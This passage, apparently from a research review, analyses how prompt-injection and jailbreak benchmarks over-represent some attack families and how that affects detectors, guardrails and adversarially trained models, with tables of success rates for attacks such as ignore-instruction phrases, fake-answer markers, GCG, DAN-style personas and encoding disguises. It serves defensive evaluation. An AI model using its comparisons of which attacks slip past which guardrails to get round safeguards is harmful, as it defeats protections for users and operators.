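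If reviewers hold back the most damaging attacks, public text will lean toward milder ones. HackAPrompt is an example of milder attacks being published in full. Its organizers released the dataset without first giving companies special access, partly because they considered its contents harmless. The fixed phrase therefore made the attacks easier to publish as well as easier to score.

0DIN's records list a vulnerability type even for withheld attacks, so an auditor can compare the mix of types in the full records with the mix in the withheld ones. A large difference would mean that the approval process has changed the apparent shares. Similar mixes would suggest that it has not skewed the shares of vulnerability types, but the withheld attacks could still differ in how they are constructed.

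Private data does not always contain rare families. Damianakis and Psounis say that Lakera, the company behind Gandalf, has kept more than 40 million raw submissions private. Publishing the full logs might reveal unusual constructions, but it would also add an enormous number of attempts to extract a secret. That is already the most common goal in PICorpus, so the collection could become more concentrated.

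### Some families may deserve their share

An attack family can be common without any of these causes. It might work better than the alternatives, cost attackers less, or have more real variants.

Effectiveness is a poor explanation for at least one famous attack. Chen, Piet and colleagues measured how often different injections made two undefended models print a chosen word:

| Attack | Llama | Mistral |
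|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6% | 5% |
| Instruction to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 11% |
| Fake answer with unrelated section markers | 29% | 71% |
| Fake answer with the application's real markers | 96% | 96% |
| GCG | 97% | 99% |

These were small models from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Still, telling the model to ignore its instructions was already a standard attack then, even though it was much less effective than a fake answer. The instruction's ease of use is a better explanation. Anyone can write one without knowing anything about the application, whereas the best fake answer needs the exact markers that separate the application's instructions from its data. GCG needs access to the model's gradients and a lot of computing time. An attacker who knows little about the target may reasonably start with a weak attack that takes almost no effort.

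Real incidents offer some support for the innocent explanation too. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed attacks from 2024 to 2026:

| Class | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of curated templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 13 | 100% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 5 | 38% | 35% |
| Social engineering | 2 | 15% | 29% |
| Scenario framing | 2 | 15% | 14% |
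| Output coercion | 2 | 15% | 8% |
| Obfuscation | 1 | 8% | 5% |

The incidents look much more like the curated benchmarks than like LLMail-Inject, where obfuscation appeared in most templates. If these incidents are typical, the benchmarks are uneven partly because real attacks are uneven. But 13 incidents are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for structural spoofing's share runs from about 18% to 64%, and Damianakis and Psounis warn that the sample leans toward systems connected to tools. They add that many of these incidents relied mainly on how the attack was delivered, such as in text hidden from human readers, which the classes don't record.

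The third possibility, a larger number of real variants, probably applies to encodings. garak has 20 encoding probes because there are many ways to encode a sentence, and a model may decode some of them but not others. Removing duplicates would not and should not shrink this family much. But the variants may matter less to a defender who can decode several of them with the same software before filtering the text.

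Datasets that record whether each attempt succeeded, as HackAPrompt does, allow a more direct test. Suppose 40% of the attempts in a contest use role-play. If role-play also accounts for 40% of the successes, it works no better than the average attack, and its popularity needs another explanation. If it accounts for 70%, contestants had a good reason to use it. The auditor should make this comparison separately for each challenge and model, because otherwise a family tried mostly on easy targets would look more effective than it is.

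## How to test whether the imbalance weakens detectors and trained defenses

An uneven dataset weakens a defense only if the defense misses attacks it would have caught after training on a different mix. Cross-validation, the usual test of a detector, can't show this. Researchers pool several datasets, set aside a random fifth or tenth of the rows, train the detector on the rest, and repeat until they have tested it on every row. The test rows come from the same datasets and attack families as the training rows, so a detector can do well by learning quirks of those datasets or families.

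### Leaving out more than random rows

A leave-one-dataset-out test is stricter:

1. Choose one dataset, such as a collection of emails with hidden injections.
2. Train the detector on all the other datasets.
3. Measure it on the chosen dataset.
4. Put that dataset back, leave out the next one, and continue until each has had a turn.
5. Compare the results with those from cross-validation on the same data.

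A leave-one-family-out test follows the same steps, except that the researcher leaves out every example of one attack family, whichever dataset it comes from.

| Left out of training | What the detector may still have seen | What a drop in performance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | The same datasets and families | (The starting point for comparison) |
| One dataset | The same family in other datasets | The detector relied on features of that dataset, such as its formatting |
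| One family | Only other families | What the detector learned from other families doesn't carry over |

Leaving out an attack family usually means leaving out several whole datasets too. The best estimate of the family's own effect is therefore how much more performance drops than it does when leaving out a single dataset.

Neither test changes how common a family is, except by removing it entirely. If a detector fails on a family it has never seen, it needs some examples of that family, but this doesn't show that having too many examples of another family caused the failure.

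The test examples also need to vary. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families, reports that the published prompts for one family, SAA, all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the string of characters added to it. A detector could catch every one by recognizing the request, so the evaluation adds a version with 850 different requests and tests the same requests without the added strings.

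### Results for unseen datasets

Fomin ran both kinds of test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. His detectors were probes that read the internal activations of four language models. He measured them with AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds for flagging an input.

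| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on unseen datasets | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(A point is 0.01. The drops are the ones Fomin gives, although the two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.)

These drops can mean many more ranking errors. With Llama, the detector ranked about 0.4% of pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% on unseen datasets, about 22 times the rate.

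Six of the datasets come with official test files, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on new rows from a familiar dataset with accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar dataset | Accuracy, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
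| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. The 25-point drop for jayavibhav is much too large to be explained by sampling. About half of that dataset's rows are attacks, so an accuracy of 69.1% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give.

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a sample came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations that the detectors in the tables used. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector that recognizes one of them can label its samples correctly from that alone.

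Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mix of attacks and harmless text, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop.

Fomin then looked for features that depended on a single dataset. He called a feature a shortcut if leaving out one dataset cut its weight in the detector by more than half. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts, and six of those depended on Mosscap, the large collection of attempts to extract a secret. Deleting all 14 barely changed the detector's AUC, because other features carried the same information. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

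Part of the drop in AUC may also come from how he combined the results. Each left-out dataset has its own detector, and he pooled the scores from all the detectors into one AUC. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so a score of 0.3 could indicate an attack in one dataset and harmless text in another. A detector might therefore separate attacks from harmless text well within each dataset and still look worse in the pooled figure. That would be a real problem for a company that has to choose one threshold, even if the detector could recognize the attacks.

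### Results for unseen families

If the failures came from unfamiliar attack families, leaving out a whole family should do much more damage than leaving out one dataset. For two of the three malicious categories Fomin tested, it made almost no difference:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
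| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The exception is plain harmful requests, which use no attack technique. They come from AdvBench and HarmBench, whose requests look alike to the model. When only one was missing, the other was a good substitute.

Detection rates also varied more within categories than between them. The three averages in the middle column are within nine points of each other. Among plain harmful requests, the detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, a difference of 48 points. The difference was 36 points between two sets of indirect injections and 23 points between two sets of jailbreaks.

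The clearest case is BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables. When Fomin left BIPIA out of training, the training data still contained about 11,000 indirect injections from two other datasets, yet the detector classified only 63.1% of BIPIA correctly. A shortage of indirect injections can't easily explain that result, so much of the failure on unseen data seems to come from each dataset's style, such as its formatting, rather than from the attack family's share of the training data.

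The detector may have seen many jailbreaks in training before Fomin tested it on the "unseen" jailbreak category. That category contains only two datasets, but jayavibhav and Qualifire also include jailbreaks, and Fomin doesn't say that he removed them from training. The average for indirect injections combines changes in opposite directions. Detection of LLMail-Inject improved by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also missing from training, so detection of at least one of the others must have fallen.

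"Dataset style" may also include differences that a finer taxonomy would count as separate families. For example, one of the jailbreak datasets is multilingual, while the other relies mostly on role-play. The results also depend heavily on the model. With the same training datasets, the probe detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's injections from Llama's activations and none from those of the smallest Qwen model.

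### Guardrails have very different strengths

Fomin ran four existing guardrails on the same data. The table gives the percentage of inputs that each one flagged.

| Input | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | ProtectAI | Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 73.6 | 96.6 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 8.0 | over 99.9 |
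| Attempts to extract a secret | 100.0 | 15.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| **Harmless inputs (false positives)** | **0.4** | **3.0** | **4.2** | **82.4** |

Deepset's detection rates are close to meaningless because it also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. The other detectors' rates are uneven partly because they are designed to detect different things. LlamaGuard is designed to detect harmful content, and an attempt to learn a password isn't harmful in that sense. ProtectAI's detector is designed to detect injections, so failing to flag a plain question about weapons is not necessarily a mistake, but it should have caught more than 8% of indirect injections.

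The three scores of 100% on extraction attempts are suspicious. Every attempt came with the same system prompt, an instruction to protect a password however the user asked, and Fomin gave the guardrails the whole conversation. None of the harmless datasets used that system prompt. The guardrails may have reacted to the system prompt instead of to what the user typed, especially since some of the Mosscap submissions aren't attacks.

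Differences in false positive rates can reverse a comparison between detectors. When Fomin set his probe to flag 3.0% of harmless inputs, the same rate as LlamaGuard, it caught 55.6% of jailbreaks, while LlamaGuard caught 28.9%. When he set it to match PromptGuard 2's much stricter rate of 0.4%, it caught only 20.4%, less than half of what PromptGuard 2 caught.

A detector's catch rate for one attack family can also vary widely between tests. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested version 2 of ProtectAI's detector on artificial prompts, and it caught 78.9% of the indirect injections, about ten times the rate Fomin found. Both test sets contain instructions hidden in outside text, so the label "indirect injection" is too broad to predict what this detector will catch.

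A guard model in another study also let one kind of attack through much more often than another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked the chatbot Vicuna-7B through seven safeguards, one at a time. One attack recombined sentences from a fixed pool of 30 and placed them before a harmful request. The other used a language model that read the chatbot's replies and rewrote its own prompt. The guard model, a classifier that checks both prompts and responses, let the recombined sentences through 3% of the time and the rewritten prompts 19%.

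The median budget was 720 candidate prompts per request for the recombined sentences and 24 for the rewritten prompts. A smaller budget should make an attack weaker, so it can't explain why the rewritten prompts did better. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the recombined sentences look like a jailbreak, while the rewritten requests look harmless.

The contrast is even sharper next to the results with no safeguard:

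| Safeguard | Recombined sentences succeeded | Rewritten prompts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard model stopped nearly all of the recombined attacks that would otherwise have worked, but its effect on rewritten prompts was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The system prompt showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested only recombined sentences would therefore keep the guard model and discard the system prompt. Testing only rewritten prompts might lead to the reverse choice.

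These results show that defenses have blind spots, but not that uneven training data caused them, because neither study changed the guardrails' training data. Some attacks may be harder to recognize however many examples a developer collects.

### How different are the held-out families?

In two other studies, detectors trained without whole attack families still caught nearly all attacks. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the omitted families resemble the ones used in training.

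Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. In a random split it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. They then left out one type at a time:

| Type left out | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming a special unrestricted mode | 100% |
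| Simulating a jailbreak | 96% |
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

The role-play result is the most relevant to dominance because role-play was the largest family, with about 41% of the type labels in the hand-labeled data. The detector still caught 96% of role-play attacks when they were left out of training. Ethical appeal was the rarest of the five types and the least like the others, but the detector caught 92% of it even with role-play dominating the training data.

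However, the first three types in the table belong to one broader group, so when Hawkins and colleagues left one out of training, the two related types remained, which they say helped. They also labeled most of the jailbreaks by type using classifiers with just over 80% accuracy, so some role-play prompts probably stayed in the training data under another label. The result is good evidence that these jailbreaks share a recognizable style, but weaker evidence about a type that has nothing in common with them.

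The same issue affects an even better result in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt over many messages. They left out one of four attack families at a time, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the missing family with no false positives.

The four families are four published attack tools. All four send prompts meant to reveal hidden instructions, so grouping by goal would make them one family. But their text differs, and PromptGuard 2, which reads messages one at a time, caught over 90% of prompts from two of the tools but only about 35% from a third, LeakAgent.

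The detector generalized because it mostly doesn't depend on the text. It links each message to the most similar earlier message in the session, and its final classifier uses only the strength of these links and how they connect. A tool that keeps rewording the same request produces a large cluster of linked messages, whatever the wording. The four families therefore produce very similar patterns of links, even though they differ in ways that affect PromptGuard 2. An attack that needs only one message would be a much harder test because it leaves no cluster.

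A leave-one-family-out result is easier to interpret if the researcher also reports how similar the families are. Two simple ways to check are to run a different kind of detector on the same families, as Nayan and colleagues did, or to train a classifier to tell the families apart. If the classifier can't, leaving out one family is little different from leaving out random rows.

### A few examples can go a long way

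Akhi comes closer to testing the effect of the training mix itself. His dataset has 5,441 artificial prompts, most of which give the model a task and a short document, with an extra instruction either inside the document or after it. Both attacks and harmless instructions appear in both places, so a detector can't do well just by noticing where the instruction is.

He left three types of attack out of training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. The detector scored 100% on a random split and 75.5% on the test set with the missing types. Flagging every input would have scored 66.0%. The detector caught 88.1% of the split instructions even though it had never seen one, but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks. (There were only eight attacks in other languages, too few to measure.)

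He then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much training data, same mix | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| Larger version of the same model | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| 24 examples of the missing types | 66.7% | 96.5% |

(The last row uses a slightly different test set. The drop in the second row is well within the variation between runs.)

Adding 24 examples of unfamiliar attacks to the training data helped the detector enormously, while adding more examples of familiar ones didn't help. The detector learned to catch the unfamiliar attacks even though they made up only about 1% of the attacks in training. In this experiment, the damage came from a family being absent from the training data, not from its small share.

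In another run, Akhi tested the detector on attacks that used none of the encodings or introductory phrases in the 24 examples. It caught every one, so the improvement wasn't just memorization of templates.

But the detector apparently learned to treat encoding itself as an attack, because all the encoded text in training was malicious. Akhi wrote new prompts with unfamiliar encodings, half of them malicious and half harmless. The 24 examples raised detection of the malicious ones from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless ones that the detector left alone fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The original test set couldn't reveal this problem because it had no harmless encoded text.

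The 96.5% is for a rare family with one obvious surface feature, which is easy to learn from a handful of examples. A family that looks like ordinary text, such as a polite email with one out-of-place instruction, would probably take more. The prompts were also artificial. On a public set of human-written injections, the same detector, without the 24 examples, caught only 22.2%.

### Models trained against one attack

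The same question applies to models that learn to resist attacks without a separate filter. An early and well-known example is R2D2, a training method from *HarmBench* (2024). R2D2 trains a model against only one attack, GCG, the algorithm that searches for gibberish strings.

The method keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each step, it picks eight, uses GCG to improve them against the current version of the model, and then trains the model to refuse them. It replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 steps and mixes in ordinary conversations so that the model remains useful. After 500 steps, GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, a model known for refusing readily.

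The model trained with R2D2 against only GCG was more resistant to every attack in the benchmark than a similar model trained without R2D2. It had the third-lowest average attack success rate of the 33 models tested. But the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes readable prompts. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need several diverse attacks to produce general resistance.

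The experiment didn't test that guess, though it is a sensible one, because it didn't include a second model trained for the same number of steps against a mixture of attacks. PAIR and TAP might have been harder to resist with any training set of that size.

Later evidence is mixed. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on that strengthens or weakens some of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words. The add-on learns from equal numbers of plain harmful requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG attacks. Trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, it raised the share of attacks that OpenChat-3.5 rejected from 43% to 92% across nine types of attack, six of which were not in training.

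Training on three types of attack was enough to improve the average across all nine, although an average can hide a weakness against one of them. But the training set was evenly mixed, so the result doesn't show what happens when one type dominates. The underlying models had also already had safety training, so the add-on may only need to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. A filter without that tendency might depend much more on its training examples.

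Results for large commercial models look different. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested famous persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play an unrestricted character, and attacks that disguise the request, for example as a code-completion task. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent.

| Attack | Type | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
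| DAN | Persona | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| DevMode | Persona | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| AIM | Persona | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SeqBreak | Disguise | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| Code | Disguise | 99 | 97 | 24 |
| Flip | Disguise | 98 | 80 | 0 |
| MultiJail | Disguise | 100 | 0 | 0 |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the personas succeeded less often than plain requests, which worked 7% and 5% of the time, respectively. Luo and Han think this is probably because developers trained these models against fixed personas. One would expect this result if developers concentrated on the most famous attacks and ignored others.

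The result is also what we would expect if personas are easier to recognize than disguises. The disguise attacks had 36 tries per request and the personas had five, but this probably matters little, since even with 36 tries, plain requests succeeded only 8% and 6% of the time. The bigger problem is that the developers' training data is private, so nobody outside can check how many personas or disguises it contained. Both models are also old now, so we can learn little about current models from the exact rates.

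### The experiment that would settle the question

The deciding experiment would vary one family's share of a fixed-size training set. Suppose each set contains 10,000 attacks from five families and 10,000 harmless inputs. One detector trains on 2,000 attacks from each family. Another trains on 9,000 from one family and 250 from each of the other four, which reduces the effective number of families from 5 to about 1.2. The key comparison is how many attacks from those four families each detector catches.

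If the second detector does worse, there are two possible reasons. It might have had too few examples of the rare families, or the 9,000 common ones might have pulled it in the wrong direction. A third, smaller training set can separate them:

| Training set | Attacks from the common family | Attacks from each rare family |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Skewed | 9,000 | 250 |
| Small and even | 250 | 250 |

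The skewed set and the small set contain the same number of rare attacks. If detectors trained on the two sets catch the rare families equally well, the extra 8,750 common attacks do no harm, and a developer only needs to collect more rare ones. If the detector trained on the skewed set does worse, dominance itself is harmful, and removing common attacks could help. That detector might also do better, if it learns something general from the common attacks.

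The studies above suggest several precautions:

- Use the same underlying requests in every family, so that the detector can't identify a family by its topic.
- Take each family from several datasets, and test on datasets that were not in training. Otherwise the experiment will partly measure dataset style.
- Include harmless text in every form that the attacks take, such as harmless encoded messages.
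- Set each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless inputs, perhaps 1%.
- Repeat the experiment with a different family as the common one, because GCG strings and role-play may not have the same effect.

The test also needs enough runs. Akhi's accuracy varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. At that level, three runs per training set would leave a standard error of about 2.7 points on the difference between two sets, so a real effect of five points could easily look like chance. Ten runs per set would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

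No one appears to have published this experiment. Akhi added a missing family but never varied the share of a dominant one. Obidov and colleagues trained on equal numbers of three types of attack, so none dominated. The comparison of training attacks for StruQ, described earlier, covered only familiar types. Fomin gave each attack category equal weight in training, which slightly reduced accuracy on unseen datasets. However, reweighting only changes how much existing examples count.

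The experiment would take little work. Fomin's code is public, his probes take minutes to train, and his collection already has three datasets of indirect injections in very different formats. Someone could train probes on data where indirect injections make up 5%, 50% or 95% of the attacks, then measure how well they detect jailbreaks. Testing rarer constructions, such as output coercion, would first require finding or writing enough examples in more than one style.

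## How to report benchmark results by attack family

A guardrail's overall detection rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and 8.0% of indirect injections. On a test set that is 80% jailbreaks and 20% indirect injections, it would catch about 60% of the attacks (0.8 × 73.6 + 0.2 × 8.0 = 60.5). With those proportions reversed, it would catch about 21%.

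The mix of attack families can also determine which of two guardrails looks better. A guardrail that caught 50% of the attacks in each family would score below ProtectAI's detector on the first test set and well above it on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, where both figures may be accurate but measure different things.

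### Four ways to combine the results

Suppose a test covers *k* families. Family *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* attacks, and the guardrail catches a share *r<sub>i</sub>* of them. The last column uses ProtectAI's two detection rates.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | Σ *n<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *n<sub>i</sub>* | 60% or 21%, depending on the mix |
| Equal-weight average | Σ *r<sub>i</sub>* / *k* | 41% |
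| Risk-weighted average | Σ *w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>*, with weights *w<sub>i</sub>* that add up to 1 | 28%, with the weights below |
| Worst family | the smallest *r<sub>i</sub>* | 8% |

The pooled average is the right figure for someone who expects real attacks to occur in the same proportions as the test attacks. It also has little random error, because every test prompt counts equally. But the proportions in most test sets depend on which attacks were easy to collect, so few users can expect real attacks to match them.

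An equal-weight average keeps one large family from dominating the result, but it depends on how the benchmark's designers divide attacks into families. If they split jailbreaks into role-play, encoding and persuasion, and the detector catches 73.6% of each, the average rises from 41% to 57% even though the detector hasn't changed.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 guardrails, show how hard this is to avoid. They made nine versions of each of 720 requests, and nearly all were usable, giving 6,406 prompts. Eight of the 13 jailbreak techniques each have their own version. The other five, including role-play, share the ninth because they cost more to generate. Six of the nine versions disguise the text, so the dataset is balanced across versions but not across broader attack families. About two-thirds of the prompts are obfuscation, and only about 2% are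 role-play.

A risk-weighted average makes the choice of weights explicit. One reasonable weight is an attack family's expected frequency multiplied by the damage a successful attack would do. Suppose a company expects nine jailbreaks for every indirect injection, but thinks a successful injection would cost it 20 times as much as a successful jailbreak. The ratio of the weights is then 9 to 20, so jailbreaks get 31% of the weight and injections get 69%, and the detector scores 28%. If a successful injection would cost only five times as much, the detector scores 50%.

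Those weights are guesses, and a vendor could choose them to flatter its product. Setting them before running the test helps prevent this, and publishing the rate for each family lets readers apply their own weights.

A defense's lowest score across attack families is the most useful figure for setting a minimum standard, since an attacker may well look for the weakest point. But it doesn't measure how likely or harmful attacks from that family are. It also penalizes thorough testing, because adding a family can lower this score but never raise it.

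Weighted and unweighted averages can agree even when accuracy varies widely between datasets. When Fomin tested his own detector on unseen datasets, its accuracy was 81.8% weighted by dataset size and 80.6% with equal weights. He reasonably took this as a sign that the large datasets were not dominating the result, but accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%.

### What 20 examples can show

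A guardrail that catches 18 of 20 attacks has the same detection rate as one that catches 1,800 of 2,000, but the rate based on 20 attacks is much less certain. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 77% to 103% for 18 out of 20, although a detection rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width.

*Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for small evaluations, therefore recommends Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson's for yes-or-no results. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attacks and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

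[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Attacks caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% | 88.6% to 91.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 2,000 of 2,000 | 100% | 99.8% to 100% |

So a guardrail that catches all 20 attacks in a family might still miss about one in six.

Small families add the most uncertainty to the two summaries meant to keep them from being overlooked. If a test contained only the families in the first two rows of the table, the equal-weight average would have a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the pooled average. Nearly all of that larger margin comes from the family with 20 attacks, which carries half the weight.

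The lowest catch rate observed in any family is noisy, and it also tends to be lower than that family's true rate. If a guardrail truly catches 90% of attacks in each of ten families, and each family is tested with 20 attacks, the lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 79% on average, purely by chance. With 2,000 attacks per family, it would be about 89%. A tester who finds a surprisingly low rate in one family should collect new examples from that family and test again before reporting a weakness.

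These intervals assume that the attacks are independent, but copies of one template are not. The ASB benchmark's 2,000 templates, for instance, share five wrappers. Survey statisticians handle such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With clusters of 400 and a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 templates provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. The interval for a 90% rate then widens to about 82% to 95%. If the wrapper alone determined whether the guardrail caught an attack, there would effectively be five observations.

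### The best guardrail changes with the attack

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations against nine jailbreak attacks on Llama 3 8B. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o scored the response five out of five for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. "Pre" means the guardrail reads the prompt, and "post" means it also reads the response. Bold marks the best result among all 13 configurations.

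| Guardrail | Handwritten | GCG | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | DrAttack | Bengali | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 13 | 13 | 49 | 10 | 4.4 | 22.7 | 91 | 23.7 |
| GuardReasoner (pre) | **0** | **0** | **3** | 1 | 8 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 92 | **13.5** |
| GuardReasoner (post) | 2.3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.2 | **10.7** | 95 | 14.1 |
| WildGuard (pre) | 0.4 | 2 | **3** | **0** | 8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 96 | 14.3 |
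| GradientCuff | 1.6 | 8 | 7 | 36 | 3 | **1.6** | 11.8 | **64** | 14.8 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 2.2 | 3 | 12 | 3 | **1** | 3.2 | 15.2 | 94 | 15.0 |
| Prompt Guard | **0** | **0** | 17 | **0** | 10 | 4.4 | 22.5 | 91 | 16.3 |

(The average also includes AutoDAN, which succeeded only 2% of the time even without a guardrail. LLM-Fuzzer mutates handwritten jailbreaks, DrAttack splits a request into pieces, and ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread an attack over several messages.)

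GuardReasoner (pre) has the best average but doesn't rank first alone against any of the nine attacks. Six configurations rank first, alone or tied, against at least one attack. Prompt Guard is perfect against handwritten jailbreaks but has no measurable effect against DrAttack, so its average could badly mislead a developer worried about one of these attacks.

X-Teaming alone accounts for about three-quarters of GuardReasoner's average, which would fall from 13.5% to 3.7% without that attack. GradientCuff would drop from fourth place to eighth, because it was the only configuration that made much difference to X-Teaming. That advantage didn't carry over to a second model, Vicuna 13B, where X-Teaming succeeded 93% of the time against GradientCuff.

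The test used 1,000 handwritten prompts but only 100 requests for most of the other attacks. Pooling everything would lower GuardReasoner's figure from 13.5% to about 8%, mainly because the handwritten prompts, the easiest attack to stop, would make up 40% of the test. With only 100 requests per attack, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the guardrail blocked anything. The Bengali requests succeeded 4.4% of the time both with and without Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard let every one of them through, and the model itself stopped most of them. On Vicuna, which refuses less reliably, the same requests succeeded 25.4% of the time with or without Prompt Guard. A results table should therefore include the undefended rate or the guardrail's own detection rate, and preferably both.

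Dividing results by prompt length and complexity, as well as by attack family, is also useful. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that no type of detector was consistently best across prompts of different lengths and complexity. Some caught long, explicit attacks but missed short ones with little context. If one family's test prompts are much longer than another's, part of the apparent difference between the families may be due to length.

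### Rankings of categories can reverse

The same problem affects claims about which attacks are strongest. Hong and colleagues ran 20 jailbreak attacks on 11 models, with each of nine defenses and with none, using the same 100 harmful requests. Some attacks and defenses need access to a model's internals, so only 1,662 combinations were possible. These produced 166,200 responses, which three automated judges scored.

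On six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, attacks that transform a request, for example by encoding it, appeared to be the strongest category. Their average success rate against defended models was 2.3 percentage points above that of attacks in which a language model helps to write the prompt. The rates for individual methods show how fragile this lead was:

| Method that transforms the request | Success against defended models |
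|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 29.8% |
| FlipAttack | 17.7% |
| CodeAttack | 13.9% |
| ArtPrompt | 6.1% |
| MultilingualJailbreak | 2.4% |

Without CodeChameleon, the category fell from 2.3 points ahead to 1.7 points behind. On five smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, methods that had help from a language model led by 3.9 points, but trailed by 2.0 without GPTFUZZER. Each category had only five methods, so these averages depend more on which methods were available than on the categories. Anyone who reports a ranking of attack families should recalculate it with each method left out in turn.

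Averages also hid weaknesses in individual models. Without a defense, the 16 attacks tested on GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but GPTFUZZER succeeded 41.8% of the time and the other 15 averaged about 2%.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Hong and colleagues saved the responses to one attack, ABJAttack, and had the HarmBench judge score them twice. This judge compares a response with a description of the harmful behavior. Given the full attack prompt as the description, it marked 83% to 94% of the responses as harmful. Given the original harmful request instead, it marked only 3% to 18%. A GPT-based judge that saw nothing but the response gave figures of 27% to 61%. (The ranges cover four versions of the attack, each written with a different language model.)

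One defense even looked harmful or helpful depending on the judge. RPO, which adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt, raised attack success by 3.2 points according to the GPT-based judge but lowered it by 2.0 points according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases. Hong and colleagues had no human labels, so their results don't show which judge is right.

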